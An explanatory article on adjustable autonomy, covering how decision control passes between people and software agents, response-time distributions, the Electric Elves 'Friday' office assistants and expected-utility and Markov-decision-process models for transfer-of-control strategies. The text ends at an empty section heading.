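# Transfer of control between humans and AI agents, and the delay it causes

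## What a transfer of control is and why it takes time

Adjustable autonomy is an arrangement in which the right to make a decision can move between a person and an agent, such as a calendar program, a robot or an automated car, while the system runs. Many automated systems are less flexible, because the designer fixes how much the machine does alone or the user has to choose between fully manual and fully automatic operation. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998) describes a system that can move between many levels of autonomy during operation. A user, another system or the system itself can make the change. Dorais and colleagues wanted this flexibility because a crew member should not have to steer a rover across long stretches of safe, dull terrain, yet a fully autonomous rover would need software for many situations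 that it would hardly ever meet. A rover that can ask a person for help is simpler to build than a fully autonomous one.

For Dorais and colleagues, a "level" of autonomy could mean several things, including how complex the rover's commands are and how long it runs unattended. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) deals more narrowly with who has the right to make a single decision. Whoever has that right at a given moment is the controller. A transfer of control moves the right from a human to an agent, or from an agent to a human.

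Suppose a user has a meeting at three o'clock. At ten to three, her calendar agent detects from her phone's location that she is still across town. Someone has to decide whether to postpone the meeting. The agent could decide, but unlike her, it has no data on whether she is about to get into a taxi or has given up on the meeting. So the agent sends her the question, and from that moment she is the controller, whether or not she is aware of it. If she answers "you decide", control goes back to the agent.

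### From request to reply

The request first has to reach the person, which takes only a moment in an office. A radio signal can take 40 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth and back, which Dorais and colleagues considered too long for anyone on Earth to steer a rover on lengthy missions. Once the request arrives, it waits along with anything else that needs that person's attention. Scerri and colleagues point out that an agent that hands many decisions to one user lowers the chance of a prompt answer to any of them, so the system itself causes some of the delay.

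The person then has to notice the message. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel used the term "inspection interval" for the time between a user's checks for new messages when no alert prompts them. They treated this interval as uncertain because it varies with where the user is and what she is doing. An alert can shorten the interval, but it interrupts other work. To estimate how disruptive an alert would be, they built a probability model of the user's attention (writing, sitting in a meeting, chatting) from evidence such as her calendar, the sound in her office and her keyboard activity, and weighted the disruption in each state by the probability of that state. Even after noticing the message, the user may finish another task, such as a phone call, before she responds.

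Understanding the question takes time too. Horvitz measured a small part of this time in LookOut, an email scheduling assistant described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He recorded how long users looked at a message before opening their calendar. This took seconds, and the time rose with the length of the message before levelling off. To answer the meeting question, the user may also need to recall who else is coming and whether they can stay later.

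She then has to decide. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews models in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold. Time pressure can lower the threshold, which makes the decision faster and possibly less accurate. A late request can therefore make her answer worse as well as later. She may also wait deliberately to see whether the traffic clears, which may improve the decision or only delay it. Finally, her reply has to reach the people in the meeting room, who can't act on her decision until they receive it.

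The total time these steps take can vary greatly for the same people. For Electric Elves, an office assistant system from 2000, Scerri and colleagues put the average reply time at five minutes for questions shown on the user's workstation and an hour for those sent to a handheld Palm device. That gap is more likely to come from noticing the question and breaking off other work than from thinking about the answer. Users took about two days on average to say whether they wanted to give a research presentation.

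When control passes from a person to an agent, the transfer still involves sending, queueing, deciding and replying. Noticing and interrupting take almost no time, since a program can check for messages continuously. Scerri and colleagues allow for an agent that fails to decide in time because higher-priority tasks are using its processor, although their sample equations treat the agent's decision as instantaneous. Understanding is often the step where the agent has the most trouble. When it gets the meeting question back, it still doesn't know what the user intends, and it can't find out by computing for longer.

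Some requests never get an answer. The connection may fail, or the user may not read the message, may read it and forget to reply, or may make a decision but not tell the agent. In each case, the agent sees only that no reply has arrived, and it often cannot tell whether one is coming.

### Response time, wait cost, time limit and deadline

The response time is the time from the transfer until the new controller's decision arrives. If the agent asks at 2:50 and the answer comes at 2:57, the response time is seven minutes. If no answer comes, it is infinite. The wait cost is the loss that the open decision has caused by a given time. It is small at 2:55 and grows quickly after 3:00, when the other participants are waiting in the room and don't know whether to stay.

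A time limit, chosen by the designer or the agent, is the longest time the recipient keeps control before the system moves on. Scerri and colleagues write H(5)A for a plan in which the human has control for up to five minutes and the agent then makes the decision itself as a fallback. Under this plan, the answer at 2:57 comes too late because the agent took control back at 2:55.

It would still have been in time for the meeting, so the time limit needs to be distinguished from the deadline. The situation determines the deadline, which is usually the time after which a decision no longer helps. Scerri and colleagues define it as the point after which the wait cost stops growing. For example, if everyone has gone back to their desks by half past three, waiting longer does no more harm. The agent can sometimes push the deadline back through a coordination change, such as moving the meeting fifteen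 minutes later, which allows more time for the decision but inconveniences the other participants.

### Describing an uncertain response time

The agent does not know the response time when it asks. At most, it has a response-time distribution, which gives the probability of each possible response time and of no response. Suppose an agent has sent 100 similar requests. Users answered 40 in the first minute, 15 of the remaining 60 in the second minute, and 40 later. They never answered the other 5.

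| Minute | Unanswered at its start | Answered during it | Density (share of all 100, per minute) | Cumulative probability at its end | Unanswered share at its end | Hazard rate (per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 40/100 = 0.40 |
| Second | 60 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 15/60 = 0.25 |

The density describes how the replies spread over time, as a share of all requests. Adding it up from the start gives the cumulative probability, which is the chance of a reply by a given time, and the unanswered share is the rest. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a reply arrives now, given that none has arrived yet, so the calculation for the second minute divides by the 60 requests still open rather than by all 100. With density f(t) and cumulative probability F(t), the unanswered share is S(t) = 1 − F(t) and the hazard rate is h(t) = f(t)/S(t).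 The table's whole-minute fractions approximate the hazard rate, which strictly applies to an instant.

The hazard rate is the useful number for an agent that has already waited a minute. Before the agent asked, the chance of a reply in the second minute was 0.15, which is the density. After a first minute with no reply, that chance is 0.25, which is the hazard rate. The chance that a reply will ever come falls from 95 in 100 at the start to 55 in 60 (about 92%) after one minute and 40 in 45 (about 89%) after two. Silence is weak evidence at first that nobody will answer, but it gets stronger as the five requests that will never be answered come to make up most of those still open.

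An average does not capture this information. Five of the hundred response times are infinite, so the average over all requests is infinite too. Leaving those five out does not solve the problem. If the 40 later replies all come in the third minute, the average over the 95 answered requests is about a minute and a half. If they take an hour, it is about 26 minutes, a time at which nobody replies. The first two minutes are identical in both cases, but a three-minute time limit would allow 95 replies in the first case and only 55 in the second.

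In one common model, the average alone determines the whole distribution. Scerri and colleagues use this model in a worked example, assuming a constant hazard rate ρ, which gives the density f(t) = ρe^(−ρt) and an average of 1/ρ. An average of five minutes then means a rate of 0.2 per minute, with about 37% of requests still open after five minutes. If a user who fits this model hasn't answered after nine minutes, she is as likely to answer in the tenth minute as she was in the first. Scerri and colleagues found this a reasonable approximation for people moving around a changing environment. The model does not fit the hundred requests, where the hazard rate falls from 0.40 to 0.25, and it cannot represent requests that never get an answer, because its unanswered share eventually shrinks to zero.

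### A better decision later or a worse one now

The agent in the meeting example has to choose between a better but slower controller and a worse one that is available immediately. Decision quality is the expected value of a controller's decision before subtracting any loss from waiting. Suppose the user's decision quality is 10, the agent's is 6, and each minute of waiting subtracts 1. If the user is certain to answer in two minutes, asking her yields 8, so the agent should ask. If she is certain to take seven minutes, asking yields 3, so the agent should decide by itself. The two options are equal at four minutes. When her response time is uncertain, the agent has to weigh the chance of a prompt reply against the chance of a late reply or none. The interruption itself also reduces the value of asking, even when she replies quickly.

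Researchers in the 1990s analyzed in some detail how this choice affects quality, but mostly left out time. The clearest example is LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability p that she wanted to schedule something. It could open the calendar unasked, ask her first, or do nothing. Horvitz gave each option one utility if she wants the service and another if she doesn't, and weighted the two by p and 1 − p. For instance, the expected utility of acting is p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted).

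The rule reduces to two thresholds on p, the probability that the user wants the service. Suppose acting has a utility of 1.0 if the user wants the service and 0.2 if not, asking has 0.8 and 0.7, and doing nothing has 0.4 and 1.0. Doing nothing is then best when p is below about 0.43, acting is best when p is above about 0.71, and asking is best in between. The thresholds shift with circumstances. If the user is concentrating on other work, an unwanted calendar window does more harm, so the probability must be higher before the program should act.

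This formula does not include response time. Scerri and colleagues objected that LookOut does not address the possibility of a late or missing response. The objection is fair for the formula but overstated for the program, which did have a time limit. If the user said nothing, LookOut waited for a time that depended on p, or longer if it detected a "hmm", and then withdrew with an apologetic gesture, taking no action. This did little harm, because the user could still open the calendar with a click.

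Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel came closer to modeling delay. Under their rule, a system should send an alert when the expected loss from leaving a message unread exceeds the expected loss from interrupting the user. They computed the first loss from a probability distribution over the time between the user's mail checks. Suppose a user last checked her mail ten minutes ago, and she checks it every 15 or every 40 minutes with equal probability. A message that arrives now will wait 5 or 30 minutes, 17.5 on average. If each minute of waiting adds 2 units of loss, the expected loss is 35, so an alert is worth sending if the interruption would cause a loss of 20. Microsoft was using Priorities, an email system built on this idea, internally in 1998, according to its page on *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*. But the distribution covers only the time until the user looks. The rule leaves out how long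 she then takes to decide and whether the system should decide in her place.

In another approach, which Scerri and colleagues attribute to James Gunderson and Worthy Martin, the agent gives up control whenever its uncertainty is high. *Autonomy control software* (1999), a workshop report by Hexmoor and Desiano, describes the research more fully. Gunderson and Martin separated uncertainty about sensor readings, outside events and the operator, and modelled each as a probability. In simulation, they found that each had a direct and independent effect on whether an agent could carry out its plan. Uncertainty is therefore a sound basis for judging how well the agent would do alone, but it is incomplete as a rule for handing over control, because a very uncertain agent would give control to its user even while she was on a plane.

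Other systems of the decade handed over control when a mistake could do serious harm or when the agent lacked the ability to decide. Scerri and colleagues conclude that earlier work commonly assumed that anyone the agent asked would decide promptly, and that research on mixed-initiative systems, in which a person and a program solve a problem together, assumed the person was continually available. These assumptions were roughly true for someone at a workstation with a calendar question on the screen, but they are much less accurate for someone across town with a handheld device while other people wait in a room for her answer.

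## Electric Elves: office assistants that waited for their users

Software agents at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute faced much the same question as the calendar agent in the example above. They belonged to Electric Elves, a system that began running day and night on 1 June 2000 to help a group of the institute's researchers with everyday coordination. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) reports that the system had about 15 agents. Nine were personal assistants, each serving one person, and the rest did shared jobs such as tracking visitors' flights or finding someone qualified for a task.

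The designers named each personal assistant Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. The assistant read its user's calendar and estimated her location from her computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and GPS outside it. It could open a dialog box on her workstation or send a message to her mobile phone or Palm VII, a wireless handheld organizer.

If a user seemed unlikely to reach a meeting on time, Friday could ask her what to do, tell the other participants' agents whether she would attend, postpone the meeting or cancel it. Friday also helped find presenters for the group's research meetings. Each user's Friday bid on her behalf in an auction, giving one value for whether she was capable of presenting and another for whether she was willing. An auctioneer agent or the human team leader then chose a presenter. The agents had no autonomy over meals when Chalupsky and colleagues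 wrote their account, so Friday asked the user whether she wanted to order lunch, and the system faxed the order to a restaurant.

Scerri and colleagues considered meeting attendance the most frequent and most difficult of these decisions. As in the earlier example, the user usually had more information than Friday, and a late answer mostly harmed the colleagues waiting for her.

### Learned rules and an unlimited wait

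The first version learned from its users when to ask them. The designers took the method from CAP, an earlier meeting-scheduling assistant that used decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to recorded facts, such as the time of a meeting or the number of people attending, to reach a recommendation. During training, Friday recorded about a dozen of these facts for each decision, then asked the user what she wanted done and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program, C4.5, then built two trees from her answers. One tree recommended an action, and the other determined whether Friday should take it without asking.

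In an early test, described in *Adaptive Agent Integration Architectures for Heterogeneous Team Members*, Tambe, Pynadath and colleagues took 58 real meetings from users' scheduling programs and randomly split them five times into 36 for training and 22 for testing. The accuracy of the predictions about autonomy usually rose to as much as 91%, or 20 of the 22 test meetings. Further examples did not help, apparently because users gave inconsistent answers about moderately important meetings.

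This test measured how well the tree predicted whether a user wanted to make a decision herself. It did not cover response times or whether she would be available to decide. A user of this system could easily want to make a decision but be unavailable, since Friday had the most reason to ask about a meeting when she was somewhere else.

In use, when the tree assigned a decision to the user, Friday waited indefinitely for her answer. Her colleagues went to the meeting room and waited, because her Friday had no answer to give them. Delay alone caused this failure. Friday had given control to the person best able to decide, and it may have predicted her wishes correctly, but it had no plan for what to do if she didn't reply.

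### The same five minutes for every question

The designers then added a fixed time limit. If the user did not reply within five minutes, Friday took back control and acted on its own. Performance improved, but the system made several serious mistakes when the group ran it around the clock.

In one case, the Friday assistant of Milind Tambe, one of the system's builders, wrongly cancelled a meeting with his division's director. Scerri and colleagues attribute the mistake to a rule that Friday had overgeneralized from its training examples. They do not mention a late reply, so the problem seems to have been a poor decision rather than delay.

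Delay and poor decisions combined in two other cases. David Pynadath's Friday reached its time limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Tambe's Friday reached its limit and volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give, again because it had learned too broad a rule from a few examples. A prompt answer or a less harmful fallback would have prevented both mistakes. The time limit also had a basic flaw, because Friday consulted the user when it had learned that she wanted to make that kind of decision herself. When the limit expired, Friday took control of a decision she had not wanted it to make.

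Another Friday, correctly applying a learned rule, postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. Any one of these postponements might have been sensible, but the rule did not account for how often Friday had already moved the meeting or how much this annoyed the other participants. Here the agent's own actions caused the delay. One longer postponement would have caused less trouble, but Friday could not plan ahead to find it.

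A five-minute limit also suited some questions much better than others. The table shows estimates of how often the limit would expire, based on the designers' average response times and the constant hazard rate described earlier.

| Question | Average response time | Share unanswered after five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown on the user's workstation | 5 minutes | 37% |
| Sent to a handheld device | 1 hour | 92% |
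| Whether the user will give a research presentation | 2 days | 99.8% |

The percentages are only approximate, but the differences are large enough to matter. A user at her desk had a reasonable chance of replying within the limit. For a user with a handheld device, the limit mostly delayed Friday's own decision by five minutes. When Friday asked about a presentation, it was almost certain to end up deciding for the user, even though a talk several days away didn't need an answer so soon.

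An agent could shorten part of the delay by choosing how to reach its user. In the prototype that Tambe and colleagues tested, an agent with a message for its user first opened a dialog box on her screen. If she did not acknowledge it, the agent considered more expensive channels, such as emailing her handheld device or asking a project assistant to tell her in person. The agent had a probability distribution for the time each channel took to deliver a message. It used another channel if the increase in the probability of delivery, multiplied by the value of the message, was greater than the channel's cost. Suppose a message is worth 10 units and an email would raise the probability that it arrives in time from 0.4 to 0.7. The email is worth sending if it costs less than 3 units. This calculation does not include the time the user takes to decide after she receives the message.

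### Planning for a late reply

The designers replaced the decision trees with a planner based on a Markov decision process. This is a model of the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take in each, the probabilities of the situations that may follow, and the rewards and penalties along the way. A standard algorithm uses the model to compute a policy, which specifies an action for each situation. The algorithm picks the action with the highest expected total reward, including later rewards and penalties.

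For a meeting, a situation included the time relative to the scheduled start, the user's location, the current controller, any reply she had given and the status of the meeting. Because the designers divided time finely, each meeting had about 2,800 situations. The model included the probabilities that the user would move, for example from her office to the meeting room, and that she would answer during the next interval. It had penalties for keeping colleagues waiting, postponing the meeting and contacting the user, with a larger penalty for a phone message than for a dialog box. It also had a reward if the meeting took place and a larger one if the user attended. The designers assumed that any answer from her would be correct.

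Chalupsky and colleagues describe one policy the planner produced. Five minutes before the meeting, if the user has not arrived, Friday asks her what to do. If she still isn't there at the scheduled start, Friday waits five more minutes, then postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without her approval. Friday still acts when the user does not answer, but it makes a coordination change that gives her time to reply or arrive. The old system could cancel the meeting if she did not answer.

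The planner could also penalize each postponement of a meeting more than the last. The designers effectively prohibited a fourth by making its penalty infinite, which ruled out almost 50 postponements of the same meeting. Wrongly cancelling a meeting also carried a high penalty, so it was better for Friday to ask the user before cancelling.

To test how response time affected the planner, Scerri and colleagues varied the average response time in the model and counted the situations in which Friday's policy was to ask the user. As the average rose, this number changed little at first and then fell sharply. The point at which it fell depended on the penalty for contacting the user. When the penalty was low, Friday would sometimes ask even if the expected wait was long, but once the expected wait was long enough, it made every decision alone.

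In tests that varied the penalty for postponing a meeting, Friday asked its user most often when the penalty was moderate. When the penalty was low, a mistaken postponement did little harm, so Friday could decide alone. When it was very high, Friday could be confident that it should leave the schedule unchanged. The user's judgment was most valuable at moderate penalties, because the right choice was less clear and a mistake still mattered. A rule that an agent should ask more often as the penalty for its actions rises would miss this pattern.

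### Letting users forbid autonomous action

A planner's policy depends on the designers' estimates of how users behave, and a user may know her own behavior better. For instance, someone who is always at her desk before meetings may know that she will answer any question there at once. Few users could express this as probabilities and rewards, so the designers added a tool for setting constraints on what Friday could do.

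Users could forbid an action in a given situation, forbid a situation entirely, or require Friday to take some action or reach some situation. Some users forbade their Fridays to move meetings to lunchtime. Others specified circumstances in which Friday could only ask, which forced it to transfer control. One such constraint applied five minutes before a meeting if Friday had already told the other participants whether the user would attend.

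The planner ruled out policies that violated these constraints, then chose among the rest. If a user's constraints ruled out every action in some situation, Friday had to avoid that situation, and therefore any earlier action that might lead to it. A single constraint could affect decisions well before the moment the user had in mind.

To measure the effect, Scerri and colleagues combined all the users' constraints, ten distinct ones in total. These eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in the version of the model they tested and reduced the time the planner needed to compute a policy by 28%. The constraints still left Friday an average of about two and a half permitted actions in each remaining situation. No individual user was willing or able to supply all ten constraints, so the planner was still necessary.

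A constraint that forces Friday to ask gives the user more control, but it can bring back the original problem. If she forbids all autonomous action and then fails to answer, Friday has no fallback. A constraint limited to the last five minutes before a meeting is safer, because Friday can act once that period is over. The risk therefore depends on how long the constraint applies and whether the user answers as promptly as she expects to.

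### Seven months of use

The group began to rely on the agents every day only after the planner had replaced the trees. Scerri and colleagues report that ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000. Their Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed, counting regular meetings cancelled for reasons such as travel. Friday usually made at least half of these changes autonomously, and users made the rest by hand.

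Chalupsky and colleagues give different totals for the system. They count 1,128 monitored meetings, of which the group rescheduled 285 (about 25%). The agents made 230 of these changes (about 81%) and people made 55. Different ways of counting meetings or cancellations might explain some of the gap, but neither paper reconciles the figures. In both papers, the agents often acted alone and users continued to intervene. Neither set of numbers measures how many of the autonomous changes were correct or how long people waited for an answer.

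The designers' evidence that the system worked well comes mainly from their own observations. Group members sent each other few emails about being late, because the Fridays passed on the information, and Chalupsky and colleagues say that people spent less time waiting in meeting rooms. According to Scerri and colleagues, the agents never repeated the serious mistakes of the earlier version. The remaining errors were usually minor, such as asking the user a few minutes sooner than necessary.

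This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about how much the planner improved on the trees. The system served one research group, some of whose members had designed it and were reporting on its success. They did not run the two versions side by side on similar meetings. They also do not say how many meetings the earlier version handled before its failures, so its failure rate is unknown. Even if nearly 700 meetings passed without a wrong cancellation, the true rate could be as high as about one in 230, at 95% confidence and assuming the meetings were independent.

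The improvement is also hard to attribute to any one change, because the planner introduced penalties for waiting and for wrong cancellations, a choice of longer postponements, and a cap on repeated postponements all at once. A cap alone would have prevented the almost 50 postponements, even with the old decision trees. Avoiding the wrong cancellations is better evidence for planning, because it required Friday to compare the risk of its own mistake with the harm of waiting longer.

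The system also had drawbacks for its users. Some felt they had less privacy, since their Fridays monitored their movements and posted their locations on a web page. They also worried about the security of the credit card details they used to order lunch. Some users began arriving a minute or two early so that Friday would not treat them as late and postpone the meeting. The agents may have improved punctuality partly by making people adapt to them, which a count of postponed meetings would not show.

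The presenter auctions show more clearly how the system coped with missing replies. Scerri and colleagues list seven, of which the agents settled five automatically. People decided the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a visitor giving the talk. Chalupsky and colleagues include one more auction, in November, which means the agents settled six of the eight. The agents did not need bids from all nine potential bidders, and one auction closed with only four. In another, the winner had bid as willing but not capable, so a completed auction did not guarantee an ideal presenter.

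The designers eventually found that the auctions did not need the full planner, because the harm from waiting was much the same for every research meeting and the group's bids, taken together, arrived in a fairly regular pattern. They replaced the planner's code for this decision with three lines that left control with a person at first and then had the agent close the auction. In a comparison using records of three past auctions, the two methods' closing times differed by 1% to 6% of the time available. Decisions about meeting attendance could not be simplified this way, because the likely response time changed whenever a user left her desk and the harm from waiting varied between meetings.

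## Calculating who should decide when the response time is uncertain

The Electric Elves designers could simplify the auctions because they could calculate how well a plan would work. Scerri and colleagues call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy. It is a sequence of transfers, time limits and coordination changes that the agent works out in advance and follows until someone makes the decision. H(5)A is a short example.

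Each strategy has an expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent should follow the strategy with the highest expected utility, but it may have many to compare. With three possible controllers, it can arrange four transfers in 81 ways, before it considers time limits or postponements.

### What goes into the calculation

Decision quality is the average value of the decisions a controller might make, weighted by their probability. Suppose the right decision about a meeting is worth 12 and a wrong one is worth −8. A user who is right 90% of the time has a decision quality of 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 8 = 10. An agent that is right 40% of the time has a decision quality of 0. Both figures can change over time, for instance as the agent collects more evidence about where the user is heading. Below, Q(t) is the user's decision quality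 at time t and q(t) is the agent's.

The density f(t) and the unanswered share S(t) describe when the user might reply. The wait cost W(t) never falls, and it stops growing at the deadline. A coordination change, such as a postponement, provides extra time v at an immediate cost c to the team.

If the user decides at time t, the result is worth Q(t) − W(t). The agent doesn't know t in advance, so the calculation multiplies this value by the density at each possible time and adds up the products from time 0 to T, written as ∫(0→T).

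### The expected utility of four strategies

The simplest strategy is for the agent to decide immediately:

EU(A) = q(0) − W(0)

If the user has control without a time limit, the sum runs over every possible response time:

EU(H) = ∫(0→∞) f(t) × (Q(t) − W(t)) dt

If she has control until time T and the agent then decides, the formula has two parts:

EU(H(T)A) = ∫(0→T) f(t) × (Q(t) − W(t)) dt + S(T) × (q(T) − W(T))

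The first part covers replies that arrive within the limit. The second covers requests still open at T, when the agent makes the decision it could have made at the start but also incurs the wait cost W(T).

A postponement changes the wait cost from the moment the agent makes it, at time s. The team has already lost W(s). From then on, costs build up as they would have v minutes earlier, so the total wait cost at a later time t is:

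L(t) = W(s) + W(t − v) − W(s − v)

The expected utility then has three parts, for replies before the postponement, replies after it, and requests that are still open at T:

EU = ∫(0→s) f(t) × (Q(t) − W(t)) dt + ∫(s→T) f(t) × (Q(t) − L(t) − c) dt + S(T) × (q(T) − L(T) − c)

The formula in the running text of Scerri and colleagues' paper reverses two of the signs, so the paper's list of equations is the better source for checking this one.

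Their equations also count only requests that eventually get a reply. If some never do, the formula for H needs another term, which subtracts the probability of no reply times the wait cost at the deadline. Without this term, an unanswered request contributes 0, so it can score better than one answered very late. The formula for H(T)A above avoids the problem because S(T) includes requests that will never get a reply. The omission doesn't affect their results, because they assume a constant hazard rate, under which every request eventually gets a reply.

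### At her desk or across town

Suppose the agent asks the user at three o'clock, when the meeting should start. Her decision quality is 10 and the agent's is 0. Each minute of waiting reduces the value by 1, there is no deadline, and her hazard rate is constant. The expected loss from waiting then equals her mean response time in minutes, so asking her without a time limit is worth 10 minus that mean.

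At her workstation, where the mean response time was five minutes in Electric Elves, asking is worth +5. On a handheld device, with a mean of an hour, it is worth −50. The agent's own decision is worth 0, so it should ask her when she is at her workstation and decide alone when she is using the handheld, even though her judgment is equally good in both places. The two options are equal at a mean of ten minutes.

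Suppose that at 3:00 the agent can also postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, which reduces utility by 3 because of the inconvenience. Nobody then has to wait in the meeting room before 3:15, so waiting for a response doesn't reduce utility until that time. The table gives the expected utility of each strategy.

| Mean response time | Agent decides now | User decides, no limit | User has 15 minutes, then agent decides | Same, with the meeting postponed |
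|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 7.00 |
| 5 minutes | 0 | 5.00 | 4.75 | 6.50 |
| 10 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.77 |
| 60 minutes | 0 | −50.00 | −11.06 | −0.79 |

The time limit reduces the loss when the agent should not have asked, but it never beats the better of the two simple strategies. With a constant hazard rate and a constant loss per minute of waiting, the prospects after 15 minutes of silence are the same as at the start, so the agent has no new reason to take control back.

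### When a postponement is worth its price

The last two columns of the table differ by the expected wait cost that the postponement saves, minus the penalty of 3 for postponing. The expected saving is 1.00 at a mean response time of one minute, 4.75 at five, 7.77 at ten and 13.27 at sixty. Scerri and colleagues prove the general rule as Lemma 2, which says that adding a postponement improves a strategy if and only if the expected wait cost it saves is greater than the penalty.

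A postponement can pass this test even when another strategy is better. At a mean of 60 minutes, it improves the third strategy by more than 10, but the agent would do slightly better by deciding alone. Of the four strategies in the table, the one with a postponement is best when the mean is between about 3 and 42 minutes. A faster user will probably answer soon without a postponement, and a slower one probably won't answer even with the extra time. In calculations where wait costs grow exponentially, Scerri and colleagues also found that a postponement was most valuable when the chance of a response was neither very low nor very high.

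The saving also depends on how the wait cost grows. In the example, the postponement replaces 15 minutes that cost 1 each with 15 minutes that cost nothing. If waiting cost 1 a minute both before and after the new start time, L(t) would equal W(t), and postponing would add its own cost without saving anything. This could happen if the other participants had already gathered and had nowhere else to go.

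Suppose the user's mean response time is five minutes and she hasn't answered by 3:15. Because her hazard rate is constant, a second postponement would again save 4.75. If the penalty for postponing is always 3, the agent should keep postponing every 15 minutes until she answers. If the penalty rises by 1 each time, the agent should postpone at most twice, because the third penalty would be 5, which is more than the 4.75 saved. If the penalty doubles each time, the agent should postpone only once, because the second penalty would be 6.

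Lemma 3 generalizes this result. For any number of postponements, some combination of response times, wait costs and decision qualities makes that number the best. A designer therefore can't choose one number for all applications. One reason to stop postponing is that each further postponement may cost more than the last. Another is that when wait costs accelerate, the first postponement slows their growth, so the second saves less. After the deadline, when the wait cost has stopped growing, a postponement saves nothing.

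### From response times to a step-by-step plan

The formulas assume that the agent chooses a strategy at the start and that nothing relevant changes except the time. Friday also had to respond when its user moved, so it used the Markov decision process described earlier, which divides the wait into short steps. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next situation, or state, depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

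For a single decision, the basic state records who has control, whether a reply has arrived and the time. The agent can transfer control, postpone or wait. Each step reduces the reward by the wait cost that builds up during it, and a reply adds the sender's decision quality. Postponing subtracts a penalty and moves the model's clock back. The process ends when a reply arrives or at the deadline. Scerri and colleagues conclude that the policy with the highest expected reward in this model corresponds to the best transfer-of-control strategy.

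The calculation uses the response-time distribution to find the probability that a reply arrives during the next step. If no reply has come by time t, the probability that one comes by time u is (F(u) − F(t))/S(t), where F is the cumulative probability of a reply. For the 100 requests in the earlier example, this gives 0.40 for the first minute and 0.25 for the second.

Suppose the user's decision quality is 10, the agent's is 6, each minute of waiting costs 0.8, and the agent must decide after two minutes. The calculation starts at the end and works backward:

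- After two minutes without a reply, the agent decides, which is worth 6.
- After one minute without a reply, waiting for the second is worth −0.8 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 6.2. This is more than 6, so the agent should keep waiting.
- At the start, asking is worth −0.8 + 0.40 × 10 + 0.60 × 6.2 = 6.92, so the agent should ask.

For simplicity, this charges a full minute of waiting even if the reply comes partway through.

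In their general description, Scerri and colleagues use the density for each step as the transition probability, without dividing by the share of requests still unanswered. In the example, this would make the probability for the second minute 0.15 instead of 0.25, the value of waiting would fall to 5.8, and the agent would take control back a minute too early. For a user with a constant hazard rate and a mean response time of five minutes, applying their formula minute by minute implies that about 35% of requests are never answered, although under the distribution all of them eventually are. The error may not have affected Friday, whose planner treated the chance of a reply as constant while the user stayed in one place.

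If the hazard rate changes over time, the state also has to record how long the current controller has had the request. Otherwise, the model can't distinguish a user who received the request a minute ago from one who has ignored it for half an hour.

An ordinary Markov decision process also assumes that the agent knows the current state, but the agent may not know whether the person has noticed its request. *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, by Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, uses a partially observable version for transfers between a driver and a car. In this kind of model, the agent assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives.

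### Comparing the formulas with the planner

Scerri and colleagues calculated expected utilities for six meeting situations and compared them with the strategies Friday's planner chose. They assumed that the user stayed where she was, that her hazard rate was constant and that wait costs grew exponentially. In the table, D stands for a postponement, and each transfer happens at the best time for its strategy.

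| Meeting and user's location | A | H | HA | HDA | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant, in her office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Small, active, away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Small, active, at the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large meeting, passive participant, in her office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
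| Large, passive, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
| Large, passive, at the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

The enormous losses from waiting without a limit come from the exponential wait cost. The cost at time t is ωe^(ωt), where ω sets how fast it grows, while the unanswered share shrinks as e^(−ρt), where ρ is the hazard rate. If ω is greater than ρ, the cost grows faster than the chance of still waiting falls, and the expected loss increases roughly as e^((ω−ρ)t) until the deadline. With a difference of 0.1 per minute and a deadline 400 minutes away, that factor is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. No meeting could do that much harm relative to a decision worth about 15. The figures are good evidence that Friday needed a fallback under these assumptions, but their size mostly reflects the choice of curve and the time until the deadline.

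Asking a user in her office about a small meeting and then taking control back is worth 27 more than deciding alone. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, it adds nothing. The formulas leave out the penalty for interrupting her, and including even a small one would make deciding alone the better choice in that row. Adding a postponement after the request changes the result by 0.15 or less in three rows. It does the most harm in the two rows where the user is away, because the team is penalized for extra time that she probably won't use.

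If we ignore the initial postponements, the planner's choice has the highest expected utility in every row, tied with A in one. But the planner began with two postponements in four of the six situations, which the formulas did not predict. Scerri and colleagues explain that these postponements gave Friday time to reduce its uncertainty, an effect the simpler model leaves out. The agreement helps confirm that the planner did what its designers intended, but it can't show that the strategies were right for real users, because both calculations rely on the same estimates of response times and costs, which the designers made.

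The model also helps explain why the five-minute limit failed in the early version of Electric Elves. H(5)A works well if Friday's decision quality is close to the user's, since little is lost when the limit expires and Friday decides, but it does very badly if the user's decision quality is ten times as high, which was plausible for important meetings.

### Tests beyond the office

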